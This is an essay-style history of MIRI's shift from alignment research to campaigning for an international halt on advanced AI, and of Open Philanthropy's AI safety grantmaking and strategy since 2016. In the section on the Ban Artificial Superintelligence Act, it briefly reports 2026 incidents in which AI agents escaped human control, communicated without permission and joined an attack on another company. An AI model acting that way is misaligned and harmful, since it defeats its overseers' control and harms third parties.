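OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 people far outside the field were talking about AI. In February Yudkowsky gave a long interview to *Bankless*, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, explaining why he expected AI to kill everyone. On March 29 *TIME* published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, which went well beyond the six-month pause requested in an open letter a week earlier. He wanted an international agreement that governments would enforce, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke the rules.

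The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, left Google and began warning about the technology in public. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, was also warning about it publicly. At the end of the month hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

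That autumn Bourgon, who had run MIRI's operations, became its chief executive, and Soares became president. A bipartisan group of senators then invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI announced its new strategy only in January 2024, almost a year after the *Bankless* interview.

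### Did MIRI plan this?

In the strategy update, Bourgon wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected, and that at the start of 2023 "we would not have predicted this level of interest." Bourgon wrote this in hindsight, but it is fairly believable, since leaders gain little by telling supporters they misjudged the public.

The timing also suggests that pessimism alone did not cause the change, since MIRI was already about as pessimistic as it could be in 2022 but was not campaigning then. Bourgon says MIRI turned because it had lost more of its hope in a technical solution and because the success of its communications had made a political solution seem less unlikely. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, also impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. Until then, MIRI had thought an enforceable treaty so difficult to achieve that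 it put more hope in alignment research, even though that research had made little progress.

MIRI took time to update its official description of itself. In the written statement he gave the Senate forum on November 29, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as an organization that studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe". Yet Stewart recommended the same statement as the best account of MIRI's policy proposals. MIRI has since dated its turn to 2023 in some documents and to 2024 in at least one other, as one would expect if no single decision began it.

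The campaign therefore looks like an emergent strategy that MIRI later made official. For Yudkowsky it was deliberate, since he plainly meant his article to change policy. Mintzberg and Waters's unconnected strategy, in which one person with enough freedom follows their own pattern, fits the early months of 2023 quite well. MIRI's leaders then saw that the pattern was working and adopted it, and from then on MIRI's strategy was deliberate too. They probably adopted it before January 2024, because the announcement describes the shift as already made.

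In *robo's Shortform*, the forum user robo (2024) thought that the whole field should have been better prepared. Robo complained that for a decade, people who wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI had responded by researching how to build AI, and had considered it gauche to ask governments for a ban. Robo added that they had no plan when the public turned out to be somewhat receptive. The criticism seems fair in MIRI's case, since its leaders did not discover that a large audience would listen until one of them had spoken to it.

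### Three objectives and a dissent

The January 2024 strategy had three objectives:

1. **Policy.** MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from reckless or malicious users.
2. **Communications.** MIRI would explain its view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective.
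3. **Research.** MIRI would continue some alignment research and add research that helped with the other two.

Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research. He wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed worse. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

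MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent. Soares thought it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky wanted people to make themselves more intelligent first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then return to alignment.

The strategy update also reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers from the autumn of 2023. Most expected AGI in under ten years. The median estimate was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 because one researcher answered 52. By then MIRI had spent about ten years on agent foundations without getting a usable theory, so another decade of the same work was hard to defend as its main effort.

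Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the same document. Thiergart agreed that pushing for regulation could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over a longer period. Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers, work on safety standards, and give technical arguments to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. Thiergart thought these arguments were needed more than philosophical ones for the public, and expected persuading the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

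Nearly three years later, no government has agreed to a halt, so Thiergart was right to doubt that regulation would succeed quickly. Some companies have become slightly more open to a halt. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It is unclear whether the kind of research Thiergart wanted would have persuaded companies to go further.

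Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. One commented under the update that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. This reader argued that progress can look impossible to a field with the wrong concepts and then come suddenly. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. Another commenter worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment appeared to go well for a few years, whether or not the progress was real. A commenter who defended MIRI conceded that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. The case for the campaign therefore depends heavily on the same technical judgement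 that led MIRI to scale back its research.

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, described the campaign in May 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and its main audience was policymakers. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable, whereas advocates usually try to move it a little. In *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart listed a new website, a book and an online reference among the projects MIRI was considering.

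### Draft treaties and a bestseller

To outsiders, MIRI seemed to do little in 2024. Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that MIRI had ended 2022 with 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets, and asked what it was doing. A member of MIRI's communications team answered that changing direction had taken up much of the year.

That work included a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett and aimed to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024. Its first tasks included finding weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies and advising public bodies on standards. This was close to what Thiergart had asked for, so MIRI heeded the dissent in part.

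The team then worked on how a halt could operate. In 2025 it compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. It also helped write a draft treaty and developed it into a longer draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track advanced chips to check that nobody was exceeding the limit. The drafts counter the objection that nobody knows what a halt would involve, but they give much less reason to believe that rival governments would sign such an agreement.

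In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on September 16, 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky accepted that this would put some readers off. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening".

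The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI's fundraising post that December (MIRI, 2025). Its endorsers included Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Some journalists called it a must-read, while others dismissed it, and some critics complained that MIRI's core argument had hardly changed in many years. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned, but MIRI published it to raise an alarm and never expected a profit.

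It is harder to tell whether the book changed policy. MIRI reported that several unnamed members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but that it remained to be seen how far this would lead to action. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. This is evidence that politicians noticed the book, but it comes from MIRI and the book's authors, who had good reason to look for it.

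### Paying for the campaign

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund a campaign. At the end of 2024 it still had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. It wrote that fundraising might be easier because its new case was simpler and less technical, but warned that it would have to change its plans drastically if donors disagreed.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected its reserves to fall to $10 million. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, the largest part of which was $3.2 million for outreach. It sought to raise $6 million but raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

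About 350 people and organizations gave. More than half were new donors, but returning donors provided 62 percent of the money, so many of MIRI's old supporters accepted the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two much larger gifts that followed in early 2026: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and MIRI could now afford its campaign, mainly because of Moskovitz's gift.

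In 2026 MIRI tried a wider range of publicity. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), its writers started a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, hoping that readers who come for these subjects will become more interested in extinction. MIRI also published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead a global halt. In October Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reported that Soares had not paid into his retirement account for ten years and thought AI could cause human extinction within a decade. MIRI's governance researchers were still writing papers, and it published a memo collecting signs that China was willing to cooperate on AI.

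In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, *Do not accept*, which presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) wrote that MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. rcc liked the idea of a campaign but thought the film would persuade few newcomers because it never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. Another commenter thought the film was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. If rcc is right, MIRI has found a much larger audience but left out most of the argument it spent twenty years developing.

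### The halt in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also have to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that only matches people across a wide range of tasks. That breadth brings the bill close to the halt MIRI wants, although MIRI's halt would end once people knew how to proceed safely.

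The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterm elections, which favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. But President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced it, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

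There is no good evidence that MIRI brought the bill about. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justified the bill by citing safety pledges that AI companies had not kept and that summer's incidents, in which AI systems had escaped human control. In the best-known incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents communicated without permission, and many joined an attack on another company. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Sanders had also held a forum on extinction risk in April, which MIRI publicized without claiming any part in it. MIRI may have helped make such a bill thinkable, but the incidents and the companies' own warnings could have done that without MIRI.

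People who worry about AI now argue more about how to halt its development than about whether halting is a respectable idea. In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticized campaigners who focus on urging companies to stop unilaterally. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed but noted that Alexander still supported a global pause.

### What returned from before 2013

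MIRI had run conferences and built communities before it cut back its outreach in 2013, so the campaign was in some ways a return to earlier work. Yudkowsky was again writing for people outside the field, and MIRI's leaders were again appearing on stage. But the earlier outreach was mostly for people who might do technical work or fund it. MIRI is now campaigning to politicians and voters, asking them to prevent anyone from building the kind of machine that MIRI once hoped to build.

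MIRI's view of its own advantages also changed. In 2013 it left outreach to university groups because they had more prestige. In 2024 it argued that few scientists were being candid with policymakers or the public, and that MIRI was well placed to speak candidly to them. This did not require a university's prestige, and MIRI's independence from the AI companies probably helped.

The biggest change was in the purpose of research. In the institute's 2011 plan, publicity was meant to bring in people and money for research. Since 2024, much of MIRI's research has been on how governments could monitor chips and enforce a treaty, to make the halt it campaigns for practical. MIRI still funds a small amount of alignment research, but its leaders no longer expect that work to be finished in time unless governments first agree to a halt.

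## What did Open Philanthropy plan in 2016, and what did it fund?

Open Philanthropy became the main early funder of AI safety, but Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had spent years arguing against giving money to the field's oldest organization, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). Karnofsky first heard about the institute in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to find charities with strong evidence behind them. Donors later kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In 2011 GiveWell started a side project for giving opportunities that did not fit its usual standards. The project grew into Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

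### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky answered the donors in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent. He argued that the programmers might have chosen the wrong values or specified the right ones incorrectly, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these would probably be catastrophic. He added that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, and this one couldn't be properly tested until its makers switched the machine on.

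Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best route and start driving. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected AGI to work that way too. Such an AGI would not want anything and would have no reason to deceive its users. It could also help them design a safe agent, which would make theories written beforehand unnecessary. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect would be to increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

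He doubted the whole scenario as well. He thought specialized AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory developed earlier would be useless. Some of the institute's work seemed to him "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He gave more than a 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

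In the rest of the post, Karnofsky turned to the institute itself. He thought it had few impressive endorsements and little willingness to test itself against measurable goals, and that its staff and supporters believed, without support, that they were unusually rational. Most of its time seemed to go to activities other than AI or theory. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky and the institute's own leaders rejected some supporters' argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation.

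Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky responded only to the argument about tools, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He had earlier argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this too vague to answer his argument. Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool has held up poorly, since companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. His complaint that the theory might not fit the technology has held up much better.

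Karnofsky thought reducing global catastrophic risks was a promising cause, and he advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund and wait for better organizations. Four years later, he had a much larger fund of his own to spend but few organizations to give it to.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject has a community of experts. AI researchers were mostly ignoring the Singularity Institute, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. In September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that he had been wrong and that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science.

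*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains in more detail how Karnofsky came to this view. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks. At the strategy meeting with MIRI that October, he asked whether MIRI was engaging the most important community, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). When he later had money to give, he put far more effort than MIRI had into winning over machine learning researchers.

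Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. He had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it attracted much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the criticisms of the book unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

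Progress in AI also weakened the argument about tools. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, might make an agent easier to build than a tool. He also came to think that deep learning might make it very hard for people to see how a system reached its conclusions.

These accounts are retrospective, but dated documents support them. The 2012 post records the starting point, and in June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". The main change was in his view of the problem. He thought MIRI had become a better organization, but he was still far from convinced by its research.

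### The plan of May 2016

Karnofsky set out the plan in two posts. The first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three more specific descriptions and counted a system as transformative if it met any of them:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change.
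- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main cause of such a change.

Transformative AI is a broader category than AGI, since a system that was very good at biology and poor at everything else might qualify. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent.

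He had looked at surveys of AI researchers but suspected that most respondents had given their answers little thought. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career researchers who were also close friends. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample and that he could not publish everything behind the estimate. The 20 years will end in 2036, and progress since 2016 makes the estimate look cautious.

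The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made AI a major priority for the year. Karnofsky described this as a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was placing on any other cause, mostly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Few organizations were ready to receive large grants, and he warned that it might be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums. He expected to find grants of four main kinds:

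1. **Ready-made grants.** These would go to existing organizations and researchers already working on the risks.
2. **Technical research.** Open Philanthropy would support academic centres, workshops, individual researchers and open requests for proposals.
3. **Policy analysis.** Independent institutions would study questions of strategy, including how people might misuse AI.
4. **Fellowships and similar programmes.** These would increase the number of people who understood both the technology and its risks.

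Karnofsky acknowledged that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that early work on it might be futile. But he thought philanthropy was well suited to giving a young field steady support for many years, and that even if the first projects achieved nothing, the people who had worked on them would still be in the field when the problem became urgent.

Karnofsky's principles followed from the same uncertainty. Open Philanthropy would favour work that could be useful in many scenarios, so that it didn't have to predict what advanced AI would look like. It would consult widely before making major grants and give people with technical expertise a large part in its decisions. It would concentrate on accidents and misuse that might cause a global catastrophe, and leave job losses mostly to others, because job losses would probably come gradually and were less neglected. It would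 also keep in view the benefits of AI, which he expected to outweigh the harms.

Before publishing, his team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers outside its own circle, looking especially for sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of these were tenure-track professors or senior researchers at private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most people who had a view were broadly supportive. These conversations were limited evidence of support, because a few well-known researchers whom the team suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the subject.

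Karnofsky mainly feared doing harm through publicity. Alarming media stories could lead to hasty laws, and researchers who opposed those laws might become hostile to any discussion of risk. He wrote that "government regulation of AI today would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". It might slow down useful systems that posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it. But he was willing to fund credible analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the analysts argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

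### What it funded from 2015 to 2020

The table sorts the best-known grants by the categories of the 2016 plan. The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grant records, including *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The table leaves out the $30 million that Open Philanthropy committed to OpenAI in 2017 and many smaller grants, including several to university researchers.

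| Year | Planned category | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Technical research | Future of Life Institute, request for proposals | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | Technical research | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million |
| 2016 | Ready-made grant | MIRI | $0.50 million |
| 2017 | Ready-made grant | Future of Humanity Institute | $2.00 million |
| 2017 | Ready-made grant | MIRI | $3.75 million |
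| 2018 | Fellowships | First class of AI fellows | $1.14 million |
| 2019 | Policy analysis | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million |
| 2019 | Ready-made grant | MIRI | $2.65 million |
| 2019 | Fellowships | Second class of AI fellows | $2.33 million |
| 2020 | Ready-made grant | MIRI | $7.70 million |
| 2020 | Fellowships | Third class of AI fellows | $2.30 million |

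Open Philanthropy funded all four categories within three years of announcing them, so the programme was a largely deliberate strategy, though Karnofsky had said only what kinds of grant he intended to make and not how much each kind would get.

The 2015 grant came before the plan and helped shape it. Elon Musk had promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and the institute planned to award about $6 million in a first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after seeing the proposals. It also put Amodei on the review panel, and its programme officer Howie Lempel helped run the process.

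Two years later Open Philanthropy reviewed the result in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The competition had funded 37 projects, of which about eight had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of those eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Four other projects had probably survived the first round only because Amodei argued for them. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were presenting work they would have done anyway as safety research. The result was mixed for a plan that relied mainly on staff time, because Lempel thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified the time he had spent.

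The Berkeley grant was the plan's clearest early success in finding a leader from mainstream AI. Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, three months after Karnofsky wrote that he wanted top researchers to play leading roles. Russell's centre received eleven times as much as MIRI did that summer.

The fellowships paid for doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to the four classes from 2019 to 2022. The yearly amount fell to $1 million in 2021, then rose again. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

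The grant to the Georgetown centre is the biggest departure from what the 2016 posts suggested. It was almost twice as large as all the other grants in the table combined, even though policy analysis was the category Karnofsky was most nervous about. Its size probably reflects an opportunity that came up later. The centre's purpose still matched the plan. Karnofsky had asked for institutions "with strong policy expertise", and Jason Matheny, the centre's first director, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. The centre was to give governments analysis of AI and national security, and had no particular law to promote.

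### Paying for research it doubted

Open Philanthropy put an unusual amount of work into its first grant to MIRI. According to its account of the grant, it asked MIRI for its five best recent results. Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei reviewed the four written papers, with two of them reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

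They concluded that the agenda had made limited progress and had less potential to reduce risk than other research the funder could support. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They judged the reviewed work to be about what they would expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. One paper, on getting a computer system to reason reliably about its own proofs, impressed its outside reviewer much more than the rest.

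MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. This prediction gave MIRI a reason to discount a negative review, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that it might be missing something.

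Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. The grant was partly a reward for writing in depth about value alignment from 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It also compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI might draw more technical people into the field, and that a field needs some people who expect the standard methods to fail. However, it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and did not mention these reservations in its opening summary.

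Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Within fourteen months, a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction led to a much larger grant. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions. But it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and it had made enough other grants in the field that a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

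That reasoning makes sense for a funder that expects most of its grants to fail and a few to succeed enormously. It could also justify funding almost any unusual research, since nearly all of it has some chance of proving valuable. Open Philanthropy listed the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator for the 2019 grant of $2,652,500. The largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, came in 2020. MIRI first announced it as a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and later added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to continue the partnership.

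The 2020 grant equaled about half of what MIRI spent that year. Seven months after announcing it, MIRI reported that its main research programme had largely failed. Most of that programme was confidential, so outside reviewers could not have judged it as they had judged the five results in 2016.

The four general grants and the retraining grant add up to about $14.76 million. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a reason for stopping, and it may not have needed to decide. MIRI wrote in its 2024 end-of-year update that it had not held a fundraiser since 2019, because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research. The case for the research had also weakened, so a renewal would have been hard to justify by the standard of 2016.

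Early in 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million from the same fortune that funded Open Philanthropy. By then MIRI was campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and the gift was not for the mathematical research that Open Philanthropy's advisers had reviewed.

### Choosing the topics or choosing the people

Open Philanthropy combined an umbrella strategy (setting the boundaries) with a process strategy (choosing the people), in different proportions for different grants.

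Open Philanthropy limited its program to potential global catastrophe from transformative AI, but deliberately avoided backing only one theory of the problem. It funded Russell's work on machines that learn what people want and MIRI's work on logic, though Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's work was much less promising. A request for proposals is the simplest umbrella strategy, since the funder describes the subject and researchers decide what to propose.

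The fellowships and the grants to MIRI were closer to a process strategy. Karnofsky wrote that to build a field, a funder must support groups "based largely on their leadership and mission", even before they have immediate plans for impact. MIRI is an extreme case. Open Philanthropy doubted the content of its work and funded it largely because it valued the people and the variety they brought. By 2019 Open Philanthropy seems to have let a committee do part of the judging of these people.

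Both types require leaders to give up control of the details, but Open Philanthropy sometimes kept more control than that. For example, Amodei's interventions on the Future of Life Institute's panel influenced which projects survived. A grant large enough to start a research centre also lets the funder help decide the centre's purpose.

Open Philanthropy's funding for technical research later shifted towards open calls for proposals. In February 2025 it opened a call covering 21 research areas, to which applicants could begin by submitting a 300-word statement. It planned to spend about $40 million within five months and was willing to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. In 2015 it had helped fund another organization's grant competition because it was still learning what safety research could be. By 2025 there were enough concrete problems, and enough people able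 to work on them, for it to write a detailed list of research areas itself.

### From opposing regulation to proposing it

The clearest evidence that Open Philanthropy changed its position on regulation comes from Muehlhauser, who left MIRI in 2015 and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. In April 2023 he published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy, including licences for developing frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety tests, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He presented them as his own opinions, but Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have had a head of AI governance who proposed licences if it still thought regulation was counterproductive.

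Whether this was a reversal depends on how one reads "today" in Karnofsky's 2016 sentence. He opposed regulation then partly because he thought existing systems posed few risks and did significant good. By 2023 companies were selling much more powerful systems, and many leading researchers were publicly worried. Someone who applied the 2016 reasoning to these new facts could have supported regulation without contradiction. Karnofsky had also proposed funding analysis of when intervention would become advisable, and the Georgetown centre began producing such analysis years before most politicians were interested.

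His other objection, that regulation would drive research underground or abroad, still applied as AI improved. Several of Muehlhauser's ideas partly answered it. A government that tracks chips and controls their export can make it harder for developers to escape the rules by moving. These ideas suggest that people at Open Philanthropy had worked on the objection rather than forgotten it, so "learning" seems a better description of the change on regulation than "reversal".

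Karnofsky feared in 2016 that alarming messages would make AI researchers hostile and lead to bad laws. The warnings of 2023 were far more alarming than anything he would have recommended then, yet many researchers joined in and politicians became more willing to listen. This is some evidence that he overestimated the danger, at least for 2023. The same warnings might have gone badly in 2016, before ChatGPT made them believable. Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI supports the kind of publicity Karnofsky wanted to avoid, but Moskovitz gave it himself, so it is weak evidence about whether the grantmaker has changed its view.

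### Spending under a new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, "co" refers to collaboration and "efficient" to the organization's interest in cost-effectiveness. Its AI programme, previously called Potential Risks from Advanced AI, became the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The new name omits "risks" and includes "transformative AI", Karnofsky's term from 2016.

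The organization still funds both technical and policy work, as it promised on its earlier programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sources differ on its total spending in this area. Longterm Wiki gives about $336 million since 2014, or 12 percent of all the organization's grants, including roughly $46 million in 2023. An older Open Philanthropy programme page gives over $370 million, in more than 240 grants. The two totals may include different grants or stop at different dates.

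Outsiders cannot work out what the organization is spending in 2026 from its public grants alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field's funders, based its figures on those grants and noted that the total of the non-public ones was unknown. The organization was more open in 2016, when it published thousands of words about why it had given MIRI half a million dollars.

The newer strategy includes preparing for other donors. Good Ventures and its partner decided to spend faster now so that future donors will find projects ready to absorb larger sums, according to EA Funds' announcement of a Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, wants "a similar surge" for AI, with quick, early grants and a tolerance for failure. In 2016 Karnofsky had money but could not find enough projects, whereas the present concern is partly that new projects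 will need more funders than they have.

### How much of the field's growth can it claim?

The plan's most measurable aim was to increase the number of people working on the risks. In 2015 the field consisted of a few small institutes. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary investigation published before the 2016 plan. In September 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, about 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and other work. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He counted mainly the staff of organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so he probably missed many academics. The number has very likely grown since.

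If employing one person costs $200,000 a year, the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 would support about 230 people for a year. The number could be lower, since grants also pay for computing and events, or higher, since students and junior staff cost less. Either way, it would be a large share, though far from all, of a field that had perhaps 400 to 1,100 members at the time.

The number of people funded also differs from the number who entered the field because of the grants. Some of those 230 would have found another funder, and some people who entered because of the grants now work for companies and are no longer funded by grants. AI companies pay for much of the technical research and would probably have hired some safety researchers anyway, because customers and governments want reliable systems. ChatGPT also led many people to think the subject mattered, without any help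 from philanthropists.

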